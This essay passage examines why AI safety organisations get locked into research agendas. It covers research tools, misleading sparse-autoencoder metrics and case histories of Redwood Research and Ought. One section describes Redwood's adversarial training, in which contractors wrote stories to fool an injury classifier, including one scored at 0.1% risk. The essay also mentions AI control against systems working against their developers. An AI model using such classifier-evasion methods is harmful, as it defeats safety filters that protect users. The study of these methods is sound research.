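Pay at AI companies is a poor substitute for this evidence. Companies can usually pay more than nonprofits, which seems to give nonprofit staff an excellent outside option. But a researcher who stays at a nonprofit when she could double her salary at a company must value something else about her job. She may not mind a new agenda if she values independence or the mission, but if she values the current agenda, she could be very reluctant to give it up, and the higher salary she has already refused won't make her less reluctant.

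Training programmes also provide only indirect evidence. MATS, for example, pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. If most of its alumni found safety jobs, that would show newcomers can enter the field, but they have had only months to become attached to a method. A researcher whose agenda has lost its funding after five years may have very different prospects.

### Exit and voice

Even if staff had excellent job options elsewhere, their organization would not necessarily be more flexible. Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) distinguishes two ways people respond when an organization disappoints them. They can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). A researcher who dislikes a new agenda can resign or argue against it, and the easier it is to resign, the less she needs to argue.

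Resignations also set back the mission, though. In the earlier example, the new agenda's advantage was 6, the switching cost S was 4 and the private loss P was 5, so the organization was locked in. Suppose several other laboratories start hiring people for the old agenda. P falls to 1 because staff could continue their work elsewhere. But if the organization switched, four of them would leave, and replacing each would take 1 unit from the mission. S therefore rises to 8, which is more than the advantage of 6. The organization is no longer locked in, because keeping the old agenda is now the right choice.

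The result is different if the outside jobs call for general skills rather than experience with the same agenda. Staff who could find good work whatever the agenda have little to fear from a switch and no special reason to leave because of one. If P falls to 1 and S stays at 4, their sum is 5, and the organization switches agendas. Outside jobs can also be close to a researcher's current work, as when Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 and was able to continue similar alignment work at Anthropic.

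Being able to leave can also make staff complaints more effective. A director may ignore a complaint from someone who has nowhere else to go, but she will listen to an engineer with two job offers. Staff with good outside options are therefore less worried about keeping an agenda, but have more power to insist on it.

Hirschman also worried that the people who care most about quality would be the first to leave, taking the best-informed criticism with them. Suppose that four of a laboratory's ten researchers doubt its agenda, and three of them leave. If the director then polls the remaining seven, she will find only one doubter. Support for the agenda will have risen from 60% to 86%, although nobody has changed their mind or tried to mislead her.

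## How custom research tools favour the agenda they were built for

Researchers who resign take their skills with them but leave behind their software, data and trained models. These tools are the second premise of the argument against single-agenda organizations. A tool usually improves with each project that uses it, so an agenda with good tools can look better every year than one without them. Economists call this increasing returns, meaning that the next user gains more from something when more people have already used it. The competency trap has a similar effect, but it depends on practice. A new recruit lacks that practice but can use an improved tool on her first day.

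### How an early lead can last

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Brian Arthur showed how increasing returns can let chance decide which technology wins. In his model, people take turns choosing between two technologies, and half naturally prefer one and half the other. These people could be researchers entering a new field. Before anyone has used either tool, mathematicians get 4 units more value from tool A than from tool B, and engineers get 4 more from B. Each past user adds 1 unit to a tool's value for everyone.

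At first both groups pick their favourites. But if enough engineers happen to arrive early to give B five more users than A, mathematicians also do better with B, and from then on everybody picks it. Nobody could have predicted this from preferences alone, because it depended on who arrived first. A small subsidy for A won't reverse it, since B's lead keeps growing.

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, attributed the dominance of the QWERTY keyboard to three conditions. Typists' skills had to match their machines, a layout became cheaper to use as more people adopted it, and typists could not easily unlearn the one they knew. The United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s, but when touch typing arrived late in that decade, typists learned it on QWERTY. Employers then had a reason to buy QWERTY machines, which gave new typists a reason to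 learn the layout. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of rival machines with a more sensible layout began to offer QWERTY as well.

### Two tools in one laboratory

A laboratory can produce the same pattern on its own. For example, suppose tool A yields a benefit of 5 units per project, plus 1 for each past project that used it. Five projects have used it, so the next would gain 10 units. Tool B yields 8 units, plus 2 for each past project that used it, but no project has used it yet, so the next would gain only 8.

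| Further projects | Total if all use A | Total if all use B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33 | 30 |
| 5 | 60 | 60 |
| 6 | 75 | 78 |
| 10 | 145 | 170 |

A project leader who thinks only about her own project picks A. That raises A's payoff to 11, so the next leader has even more reason to pick it, and B never gets its first user. For the laboratory as a whole, using B for the next k projects gains

k(k − 5) / 2,

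which is positive if k is more than five. With ten projects ahead, staying with A costs the laboratory 25 units. As with the competency trap, waiting makes a move harder to justify: each further project on A adds two to the number of later projects needed to make up for the switch. After three more, the laboratory would need to have more than eleven ahead of it.

Liebowitz and Margolis think that someone can usually profit by preventing such losses. They consider firms choosing between two places, each of which becomes more attractive as more firms settle there. The landowner in the better place can offer the first arrivals low rents and recover the money from later ones. A laboratory's director is in much the same position. If she gives the first project leader 2 units to make up for using B, the second leader will get 10 from either tool and the third will get 12 from B and 10 from A, so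 she needs to persuade only the first two.

The director also needs to know how fast B improves. Staying with A is a remediable error only if somebody knew, or could have found out, that B was better in the long run. She has results from five projects with A and none with B. If she has good reason to think that B gains only 1 unit per project, and so would always be 2 units behind A, she is right to stay with A. Trying B on two projects would show her how fast it improves. Those projects would yield 18 units instead of 21, and A would miss two rounds of improvement. The trial seems worthwhile if she expects to run ten more projects, but not if she expects to run three.

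Liebowitz and Margolis also say that everyone would choose the better technology if they knew the long-run payoffs. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) found that foresight can instead make lock-in worse. Someone who expects everyone else to pick A has a reason to pick it too, even if they would all prefer B. A laboratory director can solve this problem by telling people which tool to use, but nobody can do that for a whole research field.

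The historical evidence is also disputed. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak keyboard paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis call the QWERTY case "highly problematic" and offer the video recorder as a counterexample. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but VHS outsold it within months of arriving, mainly because a VHS cassette could record for longer. So an early lead doesn't always last, even when users benefit from owning the same machine as everyone else.

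### What safety groups have built

The value of a group's tools after a change of agenda depends on what they do. TransformerLens is a software library that lets researchers read and alter a language model's internal activity while the model runs. Its developers used to rebuild every new type of model inside the library so that interpretability code written once would work on all of them. Larson (2026) explains in *TransformerLens 3.0* that this took so much effort that the library fell behind the field. The new version puts an adapter around the original model instead, and supports 9,000 models of 48 types.

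TransformerLens isn't tied to one interpretability method, so a group that gave up SAEs for another method could keep using it, though a group that started judging models only by their behaviour would have much less use for it. SAELens, a library for training and using SAEs, is narrower. Meyer said in *TransformerLens 2.0* that he had removed a recently added SAE feature and directed its users to SAELens, which kept the general library separate from the specialized one. SAELens has since added several new kinds of SAE, which makes it easy to try another variant but no easier to try something other than an SAE.

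Gemma Scope is a set of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma models and released so that others would not have to train their own. The second release covers every layer of ten Gemma 3 models and adds many transcoders, which are similar networks trained to imitate one part of a model's computation. Producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). The networks are specific to one family of models, and Google's *Gemma Scope* page refers people who work on Gemma 2 to the original release. They can still be useful for more than one method. Anthropic used DeepMind's transcoders in an open library for circuit tracing, which maps the steps inside a model that lead to an output.

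Neuronpedia, a website for browsing what researchers have found inside models, has changed direction several times without losing its audience. It began in 2023 as a reference work on the neurons of a small model, GPT-2, and then became a pixel-art game in which players wrote more than 10,000 explanations of what neurons respond to (Lin, 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*). In early 2024 its makers dropped the game and "pivoted" to sparse autoencoders (*Announcing Neuronpedia*). By 2026 the posts on Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, were mostly about newer methods, including circuit tracing and autoencoders that describe a model's activity in ordinary language.

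Private tools are harder to judge from outside. Garcon and Anthropic's other in-house software should be useful for several kinds of interpretability. But a researcher who leaves can't take the software with her, so her skill in using it is firm-specific in Becker's original sense. The alignment organizations Redwood Research and Conjecture also built their own infrastructure.

Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for testing models, is designed to be general. A researcher supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for attempting them and a way of scoring the answers, and can replace any of these without rewriting the others. A group could keep nearly all of its software if it moved from testing whether models deceive people to testing whether they help with cyberattacks.

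| Tool | After a move to a new model | After a move to another interpretability method | After a move to behavioural tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Useful with an adapter | Useful | Little use |
| SAELens | Useful, but the SAEs need retraining | Little use | Little use |
| Gemma Scope | Little use | Some use | Little use |
| Neuronpedia | Useful with new data | Useful after rebuilding | Little use |
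| Inspect | Useful | Little use | Useful |

These are rough judgements, and particular projects will be exceptions. But of the five tools, only the one that wasn't built for interpretability keeps most of its value when a group stops working on interpretability.

### When the score becomes the goal

Metrics are tools too, and a research group may depend on them more than it realizes. Researchers have mostly judged SAEs by two metrics, and a good SAE is supposed to score low on both. Reconstruction error measures how much the SAE's copy of a model's internal activity differs from the original, and L0 is the average number of SAE features active at once.

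An SAE that can't tell two concepts apart can score much better than one that separates them correctly. In ten sentences about the weather, for example, eight mention both rain and umbrellas, and two mention only rain. The model represents each concept as 1 unit in its own direction. An SAE that separates the concepts but may use only one part at a time captures rain and misses umbrellas in eight sentences, so its average squared error is 0.8. Another SAE has a single part that stands for an equal blend of rain and umbrellas. It reproduces the eight sentences perfectly and has a squared error of 0.5 on each of the other two, for an average of 0.1.

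Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found the same effect in artificial data with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. When they allowed only 5 active parts, a trained SAE that blended features had an error of 2.73, while one with the right parts had an error of 4.88. A researcher who compared the two in the usual way would reject the correct one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think that most SAEs in common use allow too few active parts, so the problem may be widespread in real models too.

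Researchers have tried to find better measures than reconstruction. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests covering several other qualities, showed that a newer design, the Matryoshka SAE, separated concepts much better, although its reconstruction was slightly worse. A laboratory that ranked designs by reconstruction alone might have passed it over. But *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of these tests and recommended dropping two, partly because an SAE's score on them could fall as its training continued.

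Chanin also compared four similar SAEs, training each from three random starting points. Only seven of 34 measurements could distinguish the four designs with any confidence, and on many of the others a different design scored best for each starting point. Four of the seven were basic reconstruction measures, so the most repeatable scores are mostly the kind that can lead researchers to reject a correct SAE.

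New designs build on whichever one won the last comparison, so a misleading score can waste several rounds of work. It can also affect the choice between agendas. Suppose a laboratory reduces its SAEs' reconstruction error by 10% every quarter. Its director can see steady progress on a graph, but a colleague who wants to study models' behaviour can't offer a comparable one, because behavioural tests don't measure reconstruction error. The director may raise her estimate of O, the old agenda's value, even though the SAEs have become no better at revealing whether a model is safe.

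People can still criticize tools they built, though. Chanin is affiliated with Decode Research, the organization behind Neuronpedia and, according to Neuronpedia, SAELens. Decode Research would have more to lose than most organizations if SAEs fell out of favour.

### The hardware lottery

Computing tools have long favoured some ideas over others. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her examples come from early computer science, when she thinks unsuitable machines made good ideas look like failures. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) gives a later example, the rise of deep learning once researchers could run it on graphics chips. It also warns that chips designed for transformers, the kind of network behind most language models,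 could lead developers to neglect text diffusion, a different way of generating text.

When TransformerLens was slow to support new models, interpretability researchers could study a supported model straight away but had to wait or do a lot of programming to study an unsupported one. An idea that worked well on older models therefore had an advantage over one that needed a newer model.

However, supporters of any failed idea can blame the hardware lottery and say that the idea never had the right machines. Hooker's cases show that good ideas have lost this way, but most ideas that lack good tools may lack them because few people found the ideas promising.

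### Tools that outlast their makers' interest

Shared tools can also make it easier to change agenda. A laboratory that moves to an agenda with good public tools doesn't have to build its own, which lowers its switching cost S. A commenter on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, counted over 500 public code repositories that relied on TransformerLens. Some came from Redwood, and others from METR and Apollo Research, which are better known for testing what models do than for studying their internals.

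Development of such tools doesn't depend on their creators' continued enthusiasm. Neel Nanda, who created TransformerLens, had not worked on it for some time when he funded two months of Bryce Meyer's work on the new version. Meyer later stepped back too, and Jonah Larson finished it. The work was fairly cheap to support; the Manifund request included $10,000 for Meyer's two months. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind also released Gemma Scope 2 after giving basic research on SAEs a lower priority, as *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* acknowledges. The team changed direction despite having some of the best SAE tools anywhere, so owning specialized tools evidently doesn't force a group to keep the same agenda.

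But public tools help only the agendas that have them. ARENA, a training programme for people entering alignment research, relied on TransformerLens to create its course and planned to update the course to use Gemma Scope 2. Its students learn to use interpretability tools before they have a job. This gives employers a reason to do more interpretability, much as a supply of QWERTY typists gave offices a reason to buy QWERTY machines. Public tools can therefore make each laboratory more flexible while still drawing the whole field towards one agenda.

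Preparing a tool for other people to use also takes time. Before releasing Neuronpedia's code, Lin and his colleagues spent about two months tidying and documenting it, and put most major changes on hold. A small group whose grant depends on research results may find this delay hard to justify.

### What AI agents can rebuild

Until recently, a group that wanted to replace its software had to pay engineers to rewrite it. AI agents have made rewriting much cheaper. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes translating the 535,496 lines of code in Bun, a program for running JavaScript, into another programming language. Sumner, who works at Anthropic, supervised up to 64 copies of a Claude model at a time, and after 11 days the new version passed all of Bun's tests. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code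 well would have needed about a year, so he would never have attempted it without AI.

At the same price per line, rebuilding a 20,000-line research library would cost about $6,000. Willison (2026) quotes the software developer Mitchell Hashimoto, who concluded from the Bun project that programming languages used to be a form of lock-in and "increasingly" aren't. Interpretability tools are becoming less of a lock-in too. Larson is working on a Claude tool that drafts adapters for new models. Neuronpedia built a new engine from scratch, with AI assistance, to run all its current methods (Lin, 2026, *Introducing: interp-engine*).

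Bun was an unusually favourable case, because its tests did not depend on the old programming language and made over a million checks on the new version. Even so, the rewrite introduced 19 known faults, which the team later fixed. Lin's team had a similar advantage, because it could compare its engine's outputs with those of other engines on more than 50 models, and it found errors in some of those other engines by doing so. A group that changes agenda wants its software to do something new, and it may have no tests for that. An AI agent can quickly write code to compute a new measure of SAE quality, but nobody can check the result against a language model's true features, because those features are unknown.

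In the two-tool example, AI agents could remove the problem entirely by giving tool B the improvements it would otherwise have gained from two projects. Tool B would then yield 12 from the start, and even a self-interested project leader would choose it. This works if the improvements are faster code and fewer bugs, but not if they are data, trained networks or people's familiarity with the tool.

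Data and trained networks still take a lot of computing to replace. When Neuronpedia opened its code in 2025, it also released over 4 terabytes of data, including more than 50 million explanations of what parts of models respond to. An agent can rewrite the website or write a program to train SAEs, but someone would still have to generate the explanations and run the training.

This cost is a weaker reason to keep the old agenda when its tools need replacing anyway. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that a firm should keep an old machine as long as running it costs less than buying and running a new one. That comparison changes when the machine wears out. Similarly, a set of SAEs becomes obsolete when researchers need to study a new family of models. Suppose the old agenda yields 10 units of value with its existing SAEs, while a new one would yield 13 but require new tools costing 4. Staying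 is better, by 10 to 9. If a new model makes the SAEs obsolete and replacing them would cost 3, staying yields only 7, so the group should switch. The best time for a group to reconsider its agenda may therefore be just before it pays for new SAEs.

Habits may be the slowest to change. David noticed that by the 1890s typewriter makers could easily change their keyboards, while typists found it harder and harder to retrain. The makers therefore adapted their machines to the typists, which helped QWERTY to last. In a later reply to critics, David suggested that economists resist historical explanations partly because they have already invested in learning another way of thinking.

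If code becomes cheap to maintain, researchers could keep their old habits, as typists did when keyboards became cheap. TransformerLens 3.0 renames many parts of a model but keeps the old names working so that existing code still runs. Larson says this has "a real maintenance cost" and may remove the old names in version 4. If AI agents did the maintenance for almost nothing, he would have less reason to remove them, and researchers could go on working in the old way for years.

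## Redwood Research: repeated changes of agenda and of staff

Redwood Research's staff had little time to form such habits. Between 2021 and 2023 the nonprofit gave up both adversarial training and interpretability and settled on a third agenda, and most of the people it had hired left. Shlegeris and Greenblatt, two of those responsible, discuss this history at length in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, which they recorded in 2025 and published in January 2026. They are frank about their mistakes, but both of them stayed at Redwood, and nobody who left takes part. The conversation is therefore better evidence about why the agenda changed than about how the changes affected everybody else.

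### A classifier for injuries in fan fiction

Redwood's founders were working on another project when they decided, in mid-2021, to do empirical alignment research. In August they started on an idea from Paul Christiano, a board member. *Redwood Research's current project* (Shlegeris, 2021) describes the aim as modifying a language model that writes fan fiction so that it never continues a story by describing somebody getting injured, while people still prefer its continuations to the unmodified model's about half the time. The injuries stood in for things a powerful AI system must never do, such as deceiving its creators.

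The model generated a continuation, and a second model, the classifier, estimated the chance that it described an injury. If the chance was too high, the system discarded the continuation and generated another. Contractors then wrote passages meant to fool the classifier, and the team trained it on the passages that succeeded. An early version of the classifier let through a story in which a character fires a gun at a man and the next sentence reveals only that the shot had the expected effect.

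The project fell well short of its aim. Ziegler (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, reported that adversarial training had neither reduced the failure rate on randomly sampled text nor removed the worst failures. Using the team's own tools, a colleague took about 40 minutes to construct a continuation in which a man dies instantly but to which the classifier assigned only a 0.1% chance of injury.

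However, Ziegler thought the team's own choices could explain the result, so he did not conclude that adversarial training fails. Most of the contractors' examples were borderline cases, so the classifier had never trained on flagrant ones. The team had also updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the final tools. After a year's work, it was therefore still largely unclear whether the agenda was worthwhile. Ziegler wanted to continue with simpler tasks that a computer could check without contractors.

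All of Redwood's technical staff, about six people at first and more later, worked on the classifier for the first six months. Four people then finished it. Much of what the team produced was useful only for the classifier. In Filan's interview *Training for Very High Reliability* (2022), Ziegler mentions that the team collected two labels for each of 100,000 test examples. Under the contractors' rules, harm to robots and skeletons didn't count, and the labellers had to ask about vampires. None of this would help anyone reverse-engineer a neural network, but Redwood still moved much of its staff to interpretability.

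The first public account of the results, in May 2022, made them sound better than they were. Several people objected, including Holden Karnofsky, another board member, and in September the team published a correction that expressed regret for the tone. Shlegeris now says he felt pressure to make Redwood look strong because it was competing with Anthropic for recruits. A group that needs to recruit people to an agenda has a reason to describe its results generously, and the donors and board members who have to judge the agenda may read the same description. Redwood's correction took only four months, partly because a board member complained.

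### Interpretability and its disappointing scores

In late 2021 Redwood's leaders decided that the classifier project had gone well, a judgment Shlegeris now considers premature, and divided the staff between adversarial training and interpretability. Anthropic had shared some unpublished interpretability work with them, and Christiano thought the direction was reasonable. Shlegeris also wanted an agenda that suited his skill in mathematics. He gave it up in little more than a year, although Shleifer and Vishny's theory of entrenchment would predict that a leader who picks a project to suit his own skills will be slow to drop it.

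One reason was causal scrubbing, a method Redwood developed to measure how good an explanation of a model's behaviour is. Roughly, if an explanation treats some of the model's internal activity as irrelevant, researchers should be able to replace that activity with activity from a different input without changing the behaviour. The more this replacement degrades the behaviour, the worse the explanation. The team scored explanations that researchers had proposed over the years, and the results were unimpressive, including for work that Shlegeris had believed in.

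Greenblatt reached a similar view by studying how language models with two to four layers predict whether the next word will be "is" or "was". Researchers usually choose behaviours they expect to be easy to explain, but he picked this one because it mattered a lot to the models' performance. He found many small rules, some of which corrected others, and no simple way to write them down. He also came to think researchers often find one mechanism behind a behaviour and mistake it for the whole explanation.

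His method split a model's calculation into the effects of single words, then of words in combination. The computing required grew very quickly with the size of the combinations, and the team wrote a lot of code to make the method practical when it could have tried something easier. The method also worked better on models with an unusual mathematical design than on standard ones, so the group was partly studying models that suited its tools. Greenblatt says he spent too long on infrastructure, and Redwood never published most of the research.

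By December 2022 both men had serious doubts. During a week's break in a course Redwood was running on mechanistic interpretability, Shlegeris wondered whether the subject made sense. He and Greenblatt also went through the problems that understanding a model's internals might solve. For most of them, they could think of an easier approach that didn't require human-readable explanations.

According to Greenblatt, Redwood's leaders were already much more pessimistic about the agenda before the course began, so Redwood was training people in an agenda that its leaders no longer believed in. Outside critics later put the number of trainees at 30 to 50. A few weeks of training sets a participant back much less than choosing the wrong job, and some trainees may have used what they learned elsewhere. Still, a group that has already announced a course or made job offers often keeps recruiting for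 a while after its leaders have changed their minds.

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind came to a similar view about three years later, which makes Redwood's decision look farsighted. Anyone who shares Leo Gao's optimism would disagree.

### From twenty people to two

Redwood's leaders had planned to double the technical staff every six months, which would have taken a group of six to 96 within two years. Money for safety research seemed plentiful, talented people wanted to do it, and the leaders expected to become good at managing them.

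| Time | Staff | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | 6 or 7 | Adversarial training |
| January 2022 | About 12 | Adversarial training and interpretability |
| Mid-2022 | About 20, with interns | Adversarial training and interpretability |
| Late 2023 | 4 full-time | AI control |
| Some time later | 2 | AI control |
| 2025 | 12 full-time | AI control and other projects |

These figures come from Shlegeris and Greenblatt, except the January 2022 figure, which assumes the first doubling started from six. AI control, the agenda Redwood settled on in 2023, aims to keep AI systems from doing serious harm even if they are working against their developers.

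Some of the decline was routine, because many of the 20 were interns or part-timers whose terms ended. Everyone on adversarial training left, mainly because the project was going badly. Several people who were keen on interpretability left after the leaders lost faith in it. Shlegeris says some people wanted to leave and he wanted some to leave. He would suggest ways a person could try to make the job work, but add that he wasn't confident it would. Greenblatt compares this to a performance improvement plan, the formal warning that many companies give before dismissing someone.

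The theory of specific skills doesn't explain these departures well, because Redwood had mostly hired generalists. When Filan asked about the team in August 2022, Ziegler described a mix of people with some machine-learning experience and "smart, energetic people" who could get a lot done. Their programming and machine-learning skills should have been useful on the next agenda too. Some of them apparently cared more about the subject they had joined to study than about staying at Redwood. Leonard-Barton would call this a matter of values rather than skills, and retraining would not have helped.

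Redwood also needed fewer people. In early 2023 several of the remaining staff joined a new project that was short of ideas rather than labour. They didn't get much done, and both they and the leaders became less keen for them to stay. The first AI control study took about four months with an average of two or three people working on it, so a staff of 20 would have had little to do even if all their skills had transferred.

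The two leaders then considered closing Redwood and looking for jobs at AI companies, which they thought would be the best places to put their new ideas into practice. They planned to publish the paper and try to draw attention to it first. When staff asked how secure their jobs were, the answer was "Not at all." This honesty gave people a chance to make other plans, but it also made Redwood less attractive to join. Shlegeris and Greenblatt eventually decided to keep Redwood open, for several reasons that they don't spell out.

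Leaders who were keeping an organization alive for its own sake would be very unlikely to make such a plan. But it may have been easy for these two to consider, because they expected to continue the same research at an AI company and so would have lost little personally by closing Redwood.

### What the critics said in 2023

In March 2023 a group of outside critics, who had spoken to current and former staff, published an assessment of Redwood. They counted about ten departures and at least two changes of direction that they considered unnecessarily disruptive. They still praised Redwood's willingness to drop an agenda, because they had seen many other organizations, especially academic laboratories, keep pursuing a poor one. They criticized Redwood for expanding projects before testing them properly, and blamed this partly on a lack of senior machine-learning researchers.

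They also thought the injury classifier's failure was predictable. Researchers had spent almost a decade trying to make image classifiers resist attacks, and the best ones still classified less than half the pictures in a standard test correctly when an attacker made barely visible changes to them. Redwood had chosen a harder task, because its attackers could write anything.

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, replied that people could tell an equally convincing story about any ambitious project that failed. He didn't object to the choice of problem, but he thought the team had been too slow to see that its approaches weren't working. After the original paper, it spent several months on simpler versions before giving up, and he thought one or two months should have been enough. He attributed some of the delay to the team's unfamiliarity with earlier research.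 At one point it was stuck for a few weeks on a standard problem that it hadn't recognized. The critics answered that they didn't object to the choice of problem either.

Steinhardt was defending work he had advised on, but his general point is good, because avoiding whatever most experts expect to fail would rule out a lot of valuable research. Shlegeris's view of the execution is close to Steinhardt's. He wishes Redwood had assumed it would be bad at its first project and chosen one that took a month. If Redwood stayed with adversarial training too long, it was probably by months rather than years, and inexperience is enough to explain the delay without assuming that anyone was protecting a job.

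Nate Thomas, then Redwood's chief executive, replied that its most important mistake had been growing too quickly. Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra, who both worked for its main donor, Open Philanthropy, had warned him about this more than once. Thomas had worried that waiting for a very clear direction would slow Redwood's learning and deny people the chance to contribute.

His answer makes the departures harder to interpret. If Redwood hired too many people, some would have lost their jobs even without a change of agenda. Money may also have played a part. The FTX Future Fund had promised Redwood $6.6 million that never arrived, though neither Thomas's reply nor the podcast gives this as a reason for shrinking.

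Open Philanthropy, Redwood's main donor, had given it $20 million in two grants, and many of the donor's staff worked in an office that Redwood ran. The critics worried that friendships and family ties would prevent an unbiased evaluation. But the closeness probably also made it easier for Redwood to change agenda, because a donor who already knew its thinking didn't need published successes on the old agenda to justify continued support. This fits the finding that voluntary organizations could change their goals without much danger as long as they kept their sponsors. Because of the same closeness, Open Philanthropy might also have continued to fund a bad agenda if Redwood's leaders had wanted to keep it.

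### Who paid for the flexibility

Redwood dropped each of its first two agendas within about eighteen months, despite having built tools, datasets and a training course for them, so it was not locked in. The fourth premise of the argument against single-agenda organizations is that staff who would lose by a change influence the decision. That doesn't seem to have been true at Redwood. Shlegeris and Thomas made most of the decisions about hiring and expansion until around early 2023. Greenblatt then gained more influence, and he was even less inclined to keep a large staff.

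Redwood's leaders seem to have given little weight to the staff's private loss P. This may well have helped the mission, but people who had joined to do the work Redwood was abandoning bore part of the loss.

An organization can change agenda quickly and still treat its people well, but the critics thought Redwood had often failed to do so. They had heard of dismissals with little warning and trial periods that lasted up to four months. They recommended shorter trials, more training and help with finding other jobs. They had also heard that Redwood was starting to give people two months' notice or feedback before letting them go.

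Nobody seems to have tracked what happened to the people who left, so how much they lost is unknown. Some probably did well, since safety groups were hiring and at least one member of the last small team went to Anthropic. People Redwood had trained were also in demand. In December 2021 Redwood brought about 40 people to Berkeley for three weeks of intensive machine learning, which is general training in Becker's sense, and Shlegeris thinks that perhaps most of them now work on AI safety. By 2023 ARC's evaluations team had three employees and two people on trial who had come through Redwood's courses and other outreach. But people who took a short course, unlike the staff who left, had not given up another job to work on an agenda that then ended.

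Losses to staff can also harm the mission. The critics knew of at least four people who had left Redwood, thought about leaving or turned down work there because of its culture and lack of diversity. Two of the people who wrote up causal scrubbing had left by then, taking their experience with them. If able applicants learn that a group replaces its staff whenever it changes direction, they may ask for more money or go elsewhere, and the switching cost S should include this effect.

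The change of agenda also delayed Redwood's mission. About a year passed between the doubts of December 2022 and the first AI control paper, and Shlegeris describes Redwood as "a little bit lost" for part of it. If Redwood had produced nothing useful in that year and expected its work to matter for five years in total, then by the formula for delays, the new agenda would have to yield 25% more per year than the old one to make up for the lost time. If the total were three years, it would have to yield 50% more. These figures are upper limits, because Redwood did finish some research in 2023.

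Redwood spent most of the year looking for a new agenda rather than learning one. The rule for changing agenda compares two known options, but Redwood gave up interpretability before it had a definite replacement. The replacement came from a meeting where Cotra suggested using the last 20 minutes to discuss what they would do if they had to align AI systems immediately. Greenblatt worked on the question for two weeks, and then for two months. He might have found this harder if he had also had to supervise a large interpretability team.

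### Direction first, then hiring

Shlegeris's main lesson is that a group should work out what it wants to do and be good at before it hires a lot of people. Thomas had reached much the same conclusion in 2023. If Redwood had spent its first year with six people and a series of short projects, it could have made the same changes with far fewer departures.

However, a group that follows this lesson and settles its direction first will tend to hire people for that direction, and they may be more specialized and more attached to it than Redwood's early recruits were. A later change would then harm fewer people but might harm each of them more.

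Shlegeris also wishes that he had thought harder about which of his strengths to build on. He now believes that Redwood's leaders are best at thinking about how AI development will go and what to do when time and resources are short. He may be right, but he also chose interpretability in 2021 based on his strengths, and has since changed his mind about which strength matters. Greenblatt puts more of the blame on the fact that they were not yet very good researchers. When Shlegeris suggests that two experienced researchers who nearly joined might have made the early years go much better, Greenblatt replies that Shlegeris may be imagining those researchers with the knowledge they have today.

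Shlegeris thinks that very ambitious research makes poor use of the strengths he now emphasizes, because it aims at a solution so good that nobody has to make difficult compromises. This may be why Greenblatt worries that Redwood has overcorrected. The ambitious projects he has in mind include learning to decode the reasoning of future AI systems that no longer reason in words, and predicting how a change in a model's training would alter its behaviour in new situations. Either project would be valuable for a wide range of systems if it worked, but could occupy several people for years without a result.

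Redwood also has financial reasons to be cautious. Shlegeris was unsure whether to spend $1 million on a dataset for AI control, even though Redwood could afford it, because he felt less secure about future funding than friends at Open Philanthropy thought he should. Such a dataset would take a long time to prepare, and Redwood would have to commit to much of the work before knowing whether the dataset would be useful.

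Redwood Research's website, *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems*, still listed AI control first among the group's areas of work as of November 2026. Redwood has now kept this agenda for about three years, twice as long as either of its first two. It also has a bigger staff than in 2023, AI companies come to it for advice, and it is known for introducing the subject. Redwood would therefore lose more by leaving AI control than it did by leaving interpretability, so its quick changes in 2022 and 2023 may not predict what it would do now. However, Greenblatt started work on a different question almost as soon as the first control paper was out, and Shlegeris thinks that was a great decision.

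## Ought, Conjecture and MIRI: three ways of leaving a research agenda

Redwood kept its name and its leaders through two changes of agenda while most of its staff left. Most of the staff of Ought, a nonprofit that studied how to split reasoning into smaller parts, moved together to a new company, leaving the nonprofit nearly empty. Conjecture, an alignment company in London, dropped several lines of research to pursue a single agenda, and its chief executive announced in 2026 that it was closing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups in the field, largely stopped looking for a technical solution and now tries to persuade the public and governments that superhuman AI is too dangerous to build.

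### Ought's experiments with people

Ought's agenda was factored cognition. Ought wanted to know when a group can complete a complex task if each member sees only a small part of it. If tasks can be split this way, people might be able to supervise an AI system's individual steps even when they couldn't judge its final answer. Language models were not yet good enough to do the steps, so Ought used human participants.

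In the second half of 2018, Ought ran about 100 participant-hours of experiments, split evenly between two apps it had written. Mosaic let people break a question into smaller questions and answer those separately. Relay had participants take turns in one shared workspace. By October 2019, more than 60 participants were putting in over 150 hours a week, and Ought was already building a successor to Mosaic. Participants now evaluated experts' work instead of breaking down and solving problems themselves, and judges could read only 650 characters.

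In a later experiment, the researchers wrote short arguments for claims about movie reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps, and said whether the step was valid. This exposed some false claims, because the arguments for them contained an implausible step. But participants disagreed a lot about which steps were valid, and Ought called the method "brittle" even for arguments of one to five steps.

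Disagreement does so much damage because errors compound across steps. Suppose each participant judges a step correctly 80% of the time, and an argument passes only if every step does. A valid argument with five steps passes 0.8⁵ of the time, or 33%. An argument with one bad step fails about 92% of the time, so the method is good at rejecting bad arguments but also rejects two thirds of the good ones. Giving each step to three people and taking a majority vote would triple the labour, but raise the accuracy per step to about 90% and the pass rate for valid arguments to 58%. This assumes people make their mistakes independently, but if the guidelines are unclear about what "valid" means, all three may make the same mistake.

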